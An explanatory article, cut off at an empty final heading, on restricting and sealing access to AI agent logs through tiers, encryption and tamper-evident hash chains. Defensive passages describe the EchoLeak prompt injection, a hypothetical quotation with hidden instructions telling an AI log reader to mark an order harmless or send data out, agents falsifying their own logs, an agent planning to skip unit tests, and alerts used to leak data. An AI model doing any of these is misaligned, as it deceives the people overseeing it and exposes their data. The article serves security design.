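# Tiered, sealed and break-glass access to AI agent records

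## What agent records contain and why access to them is restricted

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools that may search the web, read email, run code or place orders. The agent record is the stored account of one such run. It includes the agent's instructions and inputs, its reasoning text, its tool calls and their results, and any human approvals. The operator is the organization that runs the agent and holds its records.

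After an incident, the agent record is often the best and sometimes the only evidence of what happened. It also contains the words, prices and personal details of everyone whose data the agent handled, most of whom had no part in the incident. An operator could protect these people by deleting the record, but would then lose the evidence needed to learn what went wrong. Tiered, sealed and break-glass access keep the full record but restrict who may open it, when, and on whose authority.

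### A disputed order

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer uses an agent to buy supplies. On one working day the agent produces 1,000 events as it checks stock levels, compares quotes, writes to suppliers, asks managers for approval and places orders. Seven weeks later a supplier demands payment for 5,000 cartons, and the manufacturer replies that it wanted only 500.

Three events would settle the dispute. In event 412 the agent read the supplier's quotation, in event 415 a manager approved the purchase, and in event 418 the agent sent the order. If the manager approved 500 and the order was for 5,000, the agent made the mistake. If the manager approved 5,000, the manufacturer probably has to pay. The quotation might also contain a misleading minimum quantity, which would shift the blame to the supplier. The other 997 events concern different purchases and aren't needed to resolve the dispute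 over the cartons, but they contain rival suppliers' prices, employees' messages and bank details.

### What the record holds

Each event produces an event record and a payload. The event record is a short entry in a fixed format that gives the time, the tool, identifiers and a hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) of the content. The payload is the content itself, such as the prompt, document or tool output. The event record for event 418 shows that the agent called the ordering tool at a certain minute and that the call succeeded, but the number of cartons is only in the payload.

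*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposed a standard format for event records. Each record contains a unique number, a timestamp, the agent's identity and version, the session, the type of action, its outcome and a pointer to the previous event. Prompts, outputs and tool parameters appear only as hashes. The draft was an individual proposal and expired in September 2026, so it is more useful as an illustration than as a guide to what operators do.

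The contents of the payloads should depend on what investigators will want to know. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents into system factors (training, standing instructions and other design choices), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information the agent met) and cognitive errors (failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly). It also lists seven kinds of activity log entry that help to tell these causes apart. The table applies this list to the purchasing agent.

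| Entry in the log | What it could show about the cartons | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts, the standing instructions | Whether the instructions encouraged bulk buying | The manufacturer's spending limits and negotiating rules |
| User prompts | Whether an employee's request was ambiguous | The employee's own words |
| External information, such as emails and web pages | Whether the quotation was misleading or hid an instruction | Suppliers' prices and correspondence |
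| Logs of the scaffolding, the code that connects the model to its tools | Whether a filter failed or a parser misread "500" | Weak points in the manufacturer's security |
| Reasoning traces | How the agent interpreted the quotation | Much of the above, plus the agent's guesses about people |
| Responses and actions | What the agent actually ordered | Account details and commercial terms |
| Metadata, such as times and identifiers | The sequence of events | Employees' working patterns |

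Reasoning traces, actions and metadata are useful for investigating all three kinds of cause, while each of the other entries is useful mainly for one. The traces probably expose the most, because an agent tends to restate in them whatever it has just read. They can also be very informative to an investigator. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning plainly showed its plan to cheat by skipping unit tests. But a trace does not always accurately reflect how a model reached its output, so an investigator has to check it against what the agent did. Metadata exposes much less and is still useful for every kind of cause, so it is practical to give many people access to event records while restricting payloads to a few.

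EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, allowed an attacker to send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public advisories whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's request or had recognized them and complied anyway. They write that investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning traces to find out. In a live attack, these payloads would include the confidential data that the attacker was after.

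Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) call for still fuller records in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, which drew on 23 experts to work out what reports of security incidents need. Their list adds what the agent reads from and writes to its memory, the chain of delegation from person to agent to sub-agent, and the identity behind each tool call. They also want operators to keep track of authentication tokens, which can work like passwords. They want all this stored in advance because manipulated inputs may exist only briefly, and nobody can recover them later. They accept that the evidence an operator has to log differs from the information it should disclose, but leave open where to draw the line.

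Ezell and colleagues recommend storing complete logs for a default period and extending it when an investigation requires. They would also keep records longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as for an agent with access to accounts for online purchases. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after detected violations of its usage policies. Under a flat 30-day limit, the evidence about the cartons would have been deleted before anyone knew of a dispute. Ezell and colleagues suggest redacted logs for incident reports that circulate more widely. They also point out that if only a few people may see the details, outsiders cannot check an investigation's conclusions or learn much from it.

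### European duties to keep logs

European law will require some operators to keep part of this material, though not yet. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires that high-risk AI systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and monitor its day-to-day operation. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results.

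Two other articles set the retention period. *Article 19*, as published on activemind.legal, requires providers, the companies that develop a system or market it under their own name, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the system, such as the manufacturer in the example. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change the period.

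These duties were due to start in August 2026 for many high-risk systems. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as biometric identification and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers products with their own safety laws. Systems already in use by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated that month.

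Even once the articles apply, they may not secure the evidence an investigator needs. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the articles prescribe no fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation, and that six months may pass before anyone recognizes an attack that built up gradually. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, also argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls miss breakdowns in delegation and oversight between people and AI. In the carton case, a log might show that the manager clicked "approve" but not whether the screen displayed the quantity.

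An ordinary purchasing agent probably falls outside both annexes, so the manufacturer would be keeping its records mostly for its own protection. The three articles cover making and keeping logs. Regulators' power to demand them comes from other provisions, and data protection law and the operator's own rules largely determine which employees may read them.

### Tiers, seals and break-glass access

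A tier is a part of the record that a defined set of roles may read. For example, a support engineer at the manufacturer might be allowed to read all 1,000 event records at any time, but none of the payloads.

A seal is a rule, usually enforced by encryption, that nobody may read a payload until a stated condition is met. Before the supplier's complaint, neither the head of purchasing nor the chief executive can open event 412. Unsealing means opening the payload once the condition is met and someone with the right authority agrees.

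Break-glass access, named after the pane over a fire alarm, is for emergencies. It skips prior approval but triggers an alert and a mandatory later review. A seven-week-old dispute about cartons does not justify using it. If the agent were placing wrong orders at three in the morning, an engineer might reasonably open its latest payloads first and justify doing so afterwards.

If an operator relies on tiers alone, anyone whose role covers payloads can read all 1,000 of them, even when there is no dispute. A seal without tiers might let one complaint open the whole day's records to everyone in the company. When the operator uses both, the complaint can open just three payloads to the few people handling it.

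### Encryption, keys and hashes

Encryption scrambles data using a key, which is essentially a long random number. A computer with the key can quickly reverse the scrambling. If the method is sound, an attacker without the key can do little better than guess, and a 256-bit key has 2^256 possible values, or roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros. Encryption therefore reduces the problem of guarding a large record to that of guarding a small key. But if the manufacturer stores the key next to the record, a burglar can take both.

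In the simplest kind of encryption, the same key locks and unlocks data. Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. Anyone may have the public key, which can only lock data. Unlocking it takes the private key, which its owner keeps secret and which nobody can feasibly work out from the public key. This suits agent records because logging software can lock each payload with a public key when writing it, and afterwards neither the software nor the agent can read the stored copy. Key pairs also make digital signatures possible. The owner signs a document with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check who signed it and that nobody has altered it since.

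A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, the function in Sharif's format, produces 64 characters whether the input is one word or a thousand pages. Changing a comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. An event record can therefore contain the hash of a payload instead of the payload itself. When someone unseals event 418, they hash the text and compare the result with the hash in the record. If the two match, the text is what the agent's system recorded. If a payload is short and predictable, such as a quantity between 1 and 10,000, someone without access can hash all 10,000 possibilities and see which one matches, so a careful system mixes in a secret random number before hashing.

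Hashes can also link events into a chain. In Sharif's format each event record contains the hash of the one before it, so that, leaving out some formatting steps:

prev_hash(N) = SHA-256(record(N − 1))

If someone alters event record 412, the hash stored in record 413 no longer matches it. To hide the change, a forger has to rewrite all 588 records from 413 to 1,000, which a computer can do quickly. A forger who controls the whole file can therefore avoid detection unless somebody else holds a copy of the final hash or the records carry signatures that the forger cannot produce.

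### Whom the rules must guard against

Five parties might misuse an agent record or tamper with it, and a measure that stops one of them may do nothing about another.

- Curious staff already have accounts on the system and a plausible reason to be there. They might look up a colleague's messages or a friend's bid.
- Outside attackers want the record because it gathers in one place what they would otherwise have to steal from many. Some may not need to break in. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who causes an incident at a company with reporting duties, purely so that confidential information comes out in the report.
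- The operator may want to hide its own fault. It holds the record and perhaps the only key, and can delete, alter or simply decline to open what embarrasses it. Ezell and colleagues observe that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings.
- A court, an authority or an opposing party may make an over-broad legal demand. The supplier's lawyers might ask for everything from the day of the order, including their client's competitors' prices, when three events would do.
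- The agent itself may interfere. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that agents could manipulate logs to conceal malicious activity, if someone has programmed or compromised them to do so. An agent that writes its own record could leave out event 412 altogether, which is a good reason to have separate software write it.

Protecting records from over-broad demands makes it easier for the operator to withhold them. If the manufacturer alone holds the keys, it is well placed to resist a request for the whole day's payloads, but also to withhold event 418 when its own agent made the mistake. Giving an outsider some control over the keys would help prevent such withholding, provided that the manufacturer and the supplier can find one they both trust.

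## Dividing the record into tiers and assigning roles

An engineer who wants to know why the manufacturer's ordering tool failed has no use for a supplier's bank details, but a single permission for the whole record would give the engineer both. The manufacturer can avoid this by sorting the contents of each event into tiers, according to how much they expose and how often people need them. Event 418, the order for the cartons, divides into four parts:

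- The event record gives the tool, the time and the outcome.
- The tool arguments are the values that the agent passed to the tool, such as the item, the quantity and the delivery address.
- The messages, documents and results include the conversation that led to the order and the confirmation that came back.
- The reasoning text contains the agent's notes on why it chose this supplier and this quantity.

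Tool arguments are part of the payload, but they should have their own tier because they are short and reading them is often enough to answer the question. Here they would show whether the agent ordered 500 cartons or 5,000, without anyone having to read the quotation. Other tools' arguments can reveal much more, such as the whole message when the agent sends an email, so the manufacturer has to sort arguments tool by tool.

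Reasoning text needs tighter access limits than most documents because the agent restates in it what it has read. The notes on event 418, for example, may include three rivals' prices. Redacting such notes is slow because the sensitive parts can be anywhere in the text.

Credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, should not be in the record, because anyone who found a working token there could place orders as the agent. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a specification for controlling how agents use tools, forbids such secrets in logs. Investigators usually need to know only which credential the agent used, so the manufacturer can log an identifier for it, when it was issued and whether it has been revoked. This would largely meet Pustozerova and colleagues' request that operators keep track of tokens. Passwords in employees' emails are harder to keep out. Filters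 will miss some, and when the manufacturer finds one in the record, it has to change the password as well as delete the text.

### Storing content apart from event records

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for recording what software does. It uses a span to record one operation, such as a call to a model or a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommend that the span for a tool call include the tool's name and an identifier for the call, and that the span for a model call include the model's name and the amount of text processed. Tool arguments, tool results, instructions, prompts and outputs are optional, and most come with a warning that they may contain sensitive information.

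The guidance offers three ways to handle instructions, prompts and outputs. By default, the software does not record them. It can also write them into the span, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for testing, or for live systems whose storage complies with privacy rules. Or it can store them elsewhere and put only a reference in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this third option for live systems with sensitive data, partly because the operator can then control access to each store separately. At the manufacturer, an engineer could see from the span that event 418 has a payload and where it is, but would not have permission to open it in the second store.

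The default protects privacy well but would leave an investigator with almost nothing about the cartons. Sampling can cause a similar loss, because many monitoring systems keep only a fraction of spans to save money. If the manufacturer kept a random tenth of spans, the chance of keeping all three of events 412, 415 and 418 would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Under the guidance, software should offer content for external storage whether or not the span is kept, but a payload without its event record is hard to find and to place in sequence. An operator that wants evidence therefore has to enable content storage and disable sampling.

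The conventions are still in development, and the 2026 text lacks a common way of writing the references. They also leave the operator to decide who can have read access. TrueFoundry, a software vendor, advises companies to decide before they start capturing content who can retrieve it, how long to keep it and where copies may go.

### Which roles may read which tiers

The table shows how the manufacturer might assign access. Entries for sealed payloads apply only after unsealing. The affected customer is an outsider with a stake in the incident, in this case the supplier.

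| Role | Event records | Tool arguments | Messages, documents and results | Reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-call engineer | Past week | Failing tool only, until the repair | None | None |
| Security analyst | All | All | Events in an assigned case, until it closes | Events in an assigned case, until it closes |
| Privacy officer | All | None | Copies about to leave the company, to check redactions | Copies about to leave the company, to check redactions |
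| Affected customer | Its own order | Its own order | Its own quotation and the order it received | None |
| Outside auditor | Day of the order | Day of the order | Events 412, 415 and 418, until the audit ends | Events 412, 415 and 418, until the audit ends |
| Model provider | None | None | Whatever the manufacturer attaches to a support request | Whatever the manufacturer attaches to a support request |
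| AI log reader | Current run | Current run | Current run, before sealing | Current run, before sealing |

The supplier already has its own quotation and the order, so showing it those records reveals nothing new. It does not have event 415, the manager's approval. An outside auditor could read the approval and confirm the number to both sides without handing over the manager's messages.

The table's entries for the model provider cover only the manufacturer's stored record. If the agent runs on another company's model, that company receives the prompts and produces the outputs during the run, regardless of the access the table gives it. The contract with the provider and the provider's own rules determine what happens to its copy.

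### Roles, need to know, separation of duties and expiry

Under role-based access control, a company attaches permissions to roles and assigns roles to people. When an engineer moves to marketing, an administrator can remove one role instead of finding and removing dozens of separate permissions. This keeps staff out of tiers unrelated to their jobs. It does little to stop a security analyst from reading payloads out of curiosity, because the analyst's job includes reading them.

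The need-to-know principle deals with the analyst by adding a condition: the person must need this particular payload for a current task. Software can apply it through attribute-based access control. This method checks attributes of the person, the data, the action and the circumstances, as Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. For the manufacturer's analysts, the rule might be:

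allow = (role is security analyst) AND (event belongs to an assigned case) AND (case is open)

An analyst on the carton case could then open event 412 but not two colleagues' messages in event 600. However, how much the rule restricts access depends on how narrowly the case is defined. If someone defines it as "everything on the day of the order", the analyst could open all 1,000 events.

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that nobody can complete it alone. The manager who approved the cartons should not decide whether anyone may open event 415. The administrator who assigns roles should not be able to read payloads, and the people who read payloads should not be able to edit the access log. These divisions make it harder for one employee to snoop or hide a mistake, but they help much less if the company as a whole wants to hide something. Zhu and colleagues say that their protocol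 does not guarantee safety against a malicious administrator who controls both the system that enforces the rules and the one that sets them.

Access can also expire. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson, 2025) proposes replacing permanent permissions with temporary "data contracts" that specify who may read which data, for how long and for what purpose. The software copies only the data in the contract into an isolated environment, then disconnects from the main store before the reader connects. For the cartons, a contract might let two named people read three events for four hours to establish the quantity. This should limit the damage from a stolen account, because an attacker who stole an analyst's password the following week would find no payloads open. The paper comes from a company, AlienGiraffe AI, and sets out a design without testing it.

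### Cloud companies' staff

Two large cloud companies already sell access controls of this kind, which let customers limit the companies' own engineers. Microsoft offers one called Customer Lockbox for its Microsoft 365 services, including conversations with its Copilot assistant. An engineer who needs to see a customer's content to fix a problem submits a request with the support ticket number and the expected duration. A Microsoft manager must approve the request, followed by someone at the customer. If the customer does not respond within 12 hours, the request lapses. Access lasts at most four hours, and an audit log records what the engineer does.

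Lockbox combines separation of duties with an expiry time. Customers need a suitable subscription and have to switch Lockbox on. The access request contains few details, and an approver who wants more has to contact support and quote the ticket number. If the company's email is down, the approver may not ask many questions.

The version of Lockbox for Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing platform, gives customers four days to respond to a request for access. Lockbox does not apply when a court or police force demands the data, although Microsoft says it tries to redirect such demands to the customer. Microsoft lists other exceptions for the Azure version, including some emergencies and cases where an engineer accidentally sees customer data, such as while capturing network traffic to trace a fault.

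Google's equivalent is Access Approval. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval*, a cryptographic signature protects each request against tampering, and the customer can revoke access while it is active. Google may approve a request automatically during an urgent outage, and the request history shows when it has. Google disables automatic approval for customers of certain products meant to keep data under European or local control.

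### Model providers' staff

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, changed its rules for business customers twice in three months. Some of these customers had zero data retention, meaning that Anthropic did not store their prompts and outputs after processing. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days' storage for its most capable models because, it said, some attacks show up only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that no employee can read these conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example after automated systems flag it, and they cannot alter the log of their access. The Context's *Mythos Has a Hidden Price* (2026) adds that, according to Anthropic's documentation, the reviewers' software blocks copying, exporting and downloading.

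Many customers in regulated industries still could not accept the storage. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that the policy led companies including Microsoft to restrict internal use of the models. In September Anthropic announced a system that lets customers hold the stored data and the encryption keys. Automated software checks for misuse and, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, sends alerts to the customer's own staff, with no need for human review at Anthropic. The change was still under way in late November, when Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed 30-day storage as the default, with temporary zero retention for eligible customers until the new system reached them.

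OpenAI previewed a similar system in August. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that OpenAI staff will see only the category and severity of an alert, not the flagged content, while the customer receives the full alert and can choose to share more. OpenAI makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which it keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report them.

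Consumers have different terms. If they let Anthropic train on their chats, Anthropic says in *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* that it separates the chats from the user's identity before any review and limits access to a small number of staff involved in training.

These are the companies' own descriptions, and a customer can check them only in part. A customer that holds the stored data and the keys relies less on the provider's promises about its staff, but it must also decide which of its own employees can see the data.

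### AI systems that read the record

The manufacturer's agent produces 1,000 payloads a day, and a person spending two minutes on each would need about 33 hours to read them. This is a good reason to have a model read them first. The model can also check every payload without any employee seeing one. But it then has wider access than anyone else in the table, so the manufacturer should treat it as a role and limit what it can read, do and report.

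The limit on reporting matters most. In OpenAI's system, the software reads full conversations but gives OpenAI's staff only a category and a severity. Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying how people use Claude, extracts general patterns from conversations and, according to Anthropic, reports them only when a group is above a minimum size. This works for finding trends but would be useless in the carton case, where the investigator needs one particular event.

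A fixed report format limits how much information an alert can reveal. Suppose the manufacturer's AI reader must choose one of eight categories and one of four severities. Each alert then has 8 × 4 = 32 possible values and carries 5 bits of information, less than a single typed character, so it can't contain a price list. But if the reader raised an alert on all 1,000 events, the values could together encode 5,000 bits, or about 625 characters, enough for several bank account numbers. The manufacturer should therefore also cap the number of alerts.

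Prompt injection, the use of hidden instructions like those in the EchoLeak email, might make an AI reader leak data in this way. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a way around access rules, since the model follows the hostile text with the authority of whoever it works for. A supplier's quotation could contain hidden instructions for any model that reads it to mark the order as harmless, or to send rival quotations to an outside address. An AI reader with no email, web or ordering tools cannot follow the second instruction directly. It might still follow the first, and it can also make mistakes when no one is attacking it, so a person should check some of the events that it passes as harmless.

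Free-text summaries need the same protection as payloads. A summary of event 412 may repeat the supplier's prices, and if it goes into an ordinary support ticket, everyone with access to the ticket can see the prices. The manufacturer also has to consider where the reader runs, because using an outside company's model means sending that company every payload, possibly including those that the purchasing agent's own provider never stored.

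### Old permissions and exported copies

People tend to accumulate roles. Bistolfi and colleagues call this "privilege creep" and explain that companies find it easier to grant permissions than to revoke them. At the manufacturer, someone might start as an on-call engineer, cover for the privacy officer one summer and then join the security team. If nobody removes the earlier roles, this person can both open the payloads for a case and approve the redactions before the payloads leave the company. Bistolfi and colleagues cite a breach at Microsoft in which attackers got into an old test account that had built up high privileges, and used it to reach corporate mailboxes. Expiry dates on roles would help, as would software that prevents one person from holding conflicting roles.

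Some products give one person powers that a company should preferably separate. According to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, OpenAI's terms from May 2026 let a company's workspace administrator view, export and delete any user's conversations. An administrator involved in an incident could therefore read the evidence and destroy it. A company can reduce this risk by keeping a second copy that the administrator cannot access.

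Exports create copies that the tiers no longer protect. Microsoft explains how to download Lockbox's audit records and open them in Excel for easier review. But someone who has downloaded a file can forward it or keep it for years, even after their role is removed. The same is true of payloads pasted into support tickets or chat messages. Blocking downloads would prevent most casual copying, although a reader could still photograph the screen.

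### How event records can reveal a merger

Event records can reveal secrets even if every payload stays closed. OpenTelemetry's fields include the name of the workflow and an identifier for the data source the agent consulted. An employee's repeated late-night use of a workflow named "long-term sick pay" suggests an illness. A pattern of entries can also reveal something that no single entry does.

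Suppose that the manufacturer also gives agents to its finance and legal staff, and that an on-call engineer can see who started each session, when, and with which data source. The engineer notices that in two weeks the finance director, the chief lawyer and the head of pensions have started 60 sessions after eight in the evening, instead of their usual two or three. The sessions all use the contract archive, the pension database and a new data source that nobody else has used, so the engineer wonders whether the company is negotiating a merger.

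Bayes' rule shows how far these clues should move the engineer's estimate. The rule multiplies the odds of a merger before each clue by the clue's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the clue is with a merger than without one. The numbers here are invented:

- Serious merger talks take place in 1% of two-week periods, so the initial odds are 1 to 99.
- The three executives work late together in 50% of periods with merger talks and 2% of other periods. The ratio is 50/2 = 25, and the odds become 25 to 99, a probability of about 20%.
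- When they do work late together, they use this combination of data sources in 60% of periods with talks and 4% of those without. The ratio is 60/4 = 15, and the odds become 375 to 99, a probability of about 79%.

The engineer's estimate has risen from 1% to 79% without any payload being opened, and the engineer could now trade on the information or pass it to a journalist. The estimate might be wrong, since a large lawsuit could produce much the same pattern, but a false rumour can also move a share price if it leaks.

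Zero data retention at the model provider would not necessarily prevent this. Willing advises buyers to ask whether it also covers metadata, telemetry and safety signals. Within the company, the best remedy is probably to divide the event records themselves. To repair a tool, the engineer needs its name, the time, the error and a session number, but seldom the user's name or the data source. If the engineer can't see those two fields, the 60 sessions are hard to distinguish from everyone else's late work. The security analyst still needs the full entries to trace a stolen account, but could work out the merger just as easily. The manufacturer might therefore also limit the analyst's access to those fields to open cases.

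## Encrypting records so that the seal holds

If the manufacturer sealed event 412 only by removing every role's permission to read it, an administrator could restore that permission, and anyone who stole a backup of the database could bypass the restriction. Permissions also fail by accident. The clothing retailer H&M kept notes on employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs, and up to 50 managers could read some of them. *A Secure and Privacy-Friendly Logging Scheme* (Aßmuth, Duncan and colleagues, 2024) describes how the practice came to light only when a configuration error opened the data to the whole company. In 2020 the Hamburg data protection authority fined H&M €35.3 million.

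If the notes had been encrypted, the managers who were allowed to read them still could have, but anyone else who opened them because of the error would have seen only scrambled text. An administrator who lifts the access restrictions on an encrypted payload still needs the key to read it, so the key has to be stored where the administrator can't get it.

### A recorder that can write but not read

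The recorder, the software that logs the agent's events, needs a key to encrypt each payload. If the same key also decrypts, anyone who breaks into the recorder can read everything it has written. Aßmuth and colleagues rule out such a key for a company with many machines, because one badly protected machine would expose the logs of all of them. In their design, each machine holds only a public key.

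For event 418, a recorder of this kind would work as follows:

1. It generates a fresh random key and encrypts the payload with it.
2. It encrypts the fresh key with the public key. Cryptographers call this wrapping the key.
3. It stores the encrypted payload next to the wrapped key, and erases the fresh key from its memory.
4. If someone later authorizes an unsealing, the holder of the private key unwraps the key for event 418 and gives it to the investigator.

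The private key is always kept off the operator's servers, for example on a device in an outside lawyer's safe. Public-key encryption is slow, so using two layers saves time by applying it only to the short key rather than to a long document. It also lets the lawyer release the key to one payload without giving anyone the private key, which would open every payload.

An intruder who takes over the recorder in the fifth week finds encrypted payloads, wrapped keys and a public key, none of which lets them read the order for the cartons. The intruder can still read new payloads as they arrive, before the recorder encrypts them. A dishonest administrator could read new payloads more discreetly by replacing the public key with their own. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) addresses a similar attack in Sello, a system in which the services that an agent calls write encrypted receipts for the agent's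 owner. The agent presents a signed token that contains the owner's public key, so swapping the key would invalidate the signature. The manufacturer could likewise have its recorder accept only a public key that the lawyer has signed, though an administrator who can rewrite the recorder could remove that check.

The seal covers only the copy in the record. The supplier's quotation is probably still in the purchasing department's inbox, under whatever protection the inbox has.

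If the lawyer loses the private key, nobody can open the payloads again. Figuera lists this as a known limitation of Sello and leaves key recovery for later work. A spare copy would help but would give thieves a second target, which is one reason to split the key among several holders.

### Schneier and Kelsey's evolving keys

An older method protects past entries without using public-key encryption for each one. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, start with a secret, A(0), which the logging machine shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry j, the logging machine derives an encryption key from the current secret and the type of entry. It then replaces the secret with its own hash and erases the old one:

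K(j) = hash("Encryption Key", type(j), A(j))

A(j + 1) = hash("Increment Hash", A(j))

Nobody can feasibly reverse a hash function, so an attacker who breaks in at event 700 can compute the later secrets but none of the earlier ones. The trusted machine still has A(0), so it can derive every key.

Including each event's type in the key formula lets encryption enforce the tiers. Suppose an analyst who may read tool arguments but not messages asks the trusted machine for the key to event 412, which is a message, but describes it as tool arguments. The machine computes a key from the false description, so the key can't decrypt the event.

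The weakness is that whoever controls the trusted machine can read the whole log and forge entries, because the secrets that decrypt entries also authenticate them. Encrypting entries with a public key on the recorder and signing them with a separate key lets the manufacturer give read and write access to different parties.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines encrypted payloads with a way for outsiders to check that nobody has changed them. The released prototype is about 1,500 lines of Python.

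For event 418, the payload would cover the order the model proposed, the rules that checked it, the manager's approval, the command that ran and the supplier's response. It would also identify the documents the agent consulted, the software versions in use and any other agent that delegated the task. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out reasoning text because it varies between models, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and a model provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. Leaving it out is a real loss for an investigator, given how much Ezell and colleagues expect to learn from reasoning traces. The manufacturer could seal the reasoning text as an additional payload if its contract allows.

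Each event record has a fixed size. As in Sharif's format, it contains the hashes of its payload and of the previous event record, so the records form a chain. The tool's name and the time stay readable. The software that protects the record against tampering works only on event records, so anyone can check them without seeing a payload.

The recorder also groups events into epochs, which held 100 events each in most of the tests, and builds a Merkle tree for each epoch. It hashes each event record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing until a single hash, the Merkle root, is left. For 100 events, this takes seven rounds of pairing. To prove that event 418 belongs to the tree, the operator needs to supply only the seven hashes joined with its branch, one per round, which total 224 bytes, instead of the other 99 event records.

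Each epoch's Merkle root M(t) then goes into an epoch root R(t), which also includes the root of the epoch before:

R(t) = H(M(t) ‖ R(t − 1))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The first epoch uses 32 zero bytes in place of an earlier root. If someone removes a whole epoch, the next root no longer fits the one before it.

The recorder publishes each epoch root, but no event content, on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain, so the operator can't later replace the root. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a blockchain worthwhile mainly when two parties have not agreed in advance on a neutral third party. If the manufacturer and the supplier had named a timestamping service in their contract, sending the roots to that service might be cheaper and simpler.

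The table shows the overhead of each layer and what it detected in tests with simulated events. Each row adds a layer to those in the row above. A fork is a second, internally consistent version of the log that the operator shows to someone else.

| Configuration | Median time per event | Storage per event | Edits and deletions detected | Forks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logging | 20.3 µs | 272 bytes | 0% | 0% |
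| Structured event records | 6.0 µs | 476 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| Hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 bytes | 90% | 0% |
| Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 512 bytes | 100% | 0% |
| Published roots | 47.6 µs | 512 bytes | 100% | 100% |

The chain alone detected only 90% of the tampering because the researchers tampered at ten positions and one was the last event, which has no successor to expose the change. The full system takes about 27 millionths of a second longer per event than plain logging. The slowest 1% of events take about 30 milliseconds because the recorder closes an epoch and signs its root at every hundredth event. At the fees the researchers assumed, publishing the roots for 100,000 events, which the manufacturer's agent takes 100 days to produce, would cost about $2.30 on a low-fee network built on the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

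None of the five configurations lists payload encryption, so the measurements probably leave out its overhead. Figuera's measurements give a rough idea of that overhead. On a laptop, encrypting a short receipt with a public key, signing it and logging it locally took about 0.45 milliseconds, or less than half a second a day for 1,000 daily events.

### Opening three events out of 1,000

The Flight Recorder derives its encryption keys in two steps from one master secret. It uses HKDF, a standard function that turns one key into many and that nobody can feasibly reverse:

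epoch key: K(t) = HKDF(master secret, epoch t)

event key: k(t, i) = HKDF(K(t), event i)

With 100 events to an epoch, the manufacturer's day has ten epochs, and events 412, 415 and 418 all fall in the fifth. To settle the dispute, the manufacturer computes K(5), derives three event keys from it and gives only those three to an auditor, along with the encrypted payloads, the event records and the seven hashes for each. For event 418 the auditor then:

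1. decrypts the payload and reads the quantity
2. hashes the payload and compares the result with the hash in the event record
3. hashes the event record and combines it with the seven hashes to obtain M(5)
4. computes H(M(5) ‖ R(4)) and compares it with the root R(5) that the manufacturer published seven weeks earlier
5. checks that the published roots before and after it form an unbroken series.

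If the payload shows 500 cartons and every check succeeds, the manufacturer did not change the number after publishing the root, because a later change from 5,000 to 500 would make the check in step 2 fail. The auditor repeats the procedure for the quotation and the approval. The auditor cannot use these three keys to derive the keys to the other 997 payloads.

Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that the main limit is that anyone who obtains the epoch key can derive every event key in that epoch. K(5) would therefore open 97 payloads unrelated to the cartons, and the master secret would open every epoch. The researchers claim selective disclosure only for an operator that cooperates, not for one that a court compels to hand over the epoch key.

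The design also doesn't make the recorder write-only. To encrypt event 418, the recorder must hold that event's key or a key from which it can be derived, and an intruder could steal that key. The manufacturer could avoid this by keeping the Flight Recorder's hashes and published roots but replacing the derived keys with random ones, each encrypted with the lawyer's public key. There would then be no epoch key to steal or demand, although the lawyer's private key could still be used to decrypt every record.

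### Finer and coarser keys

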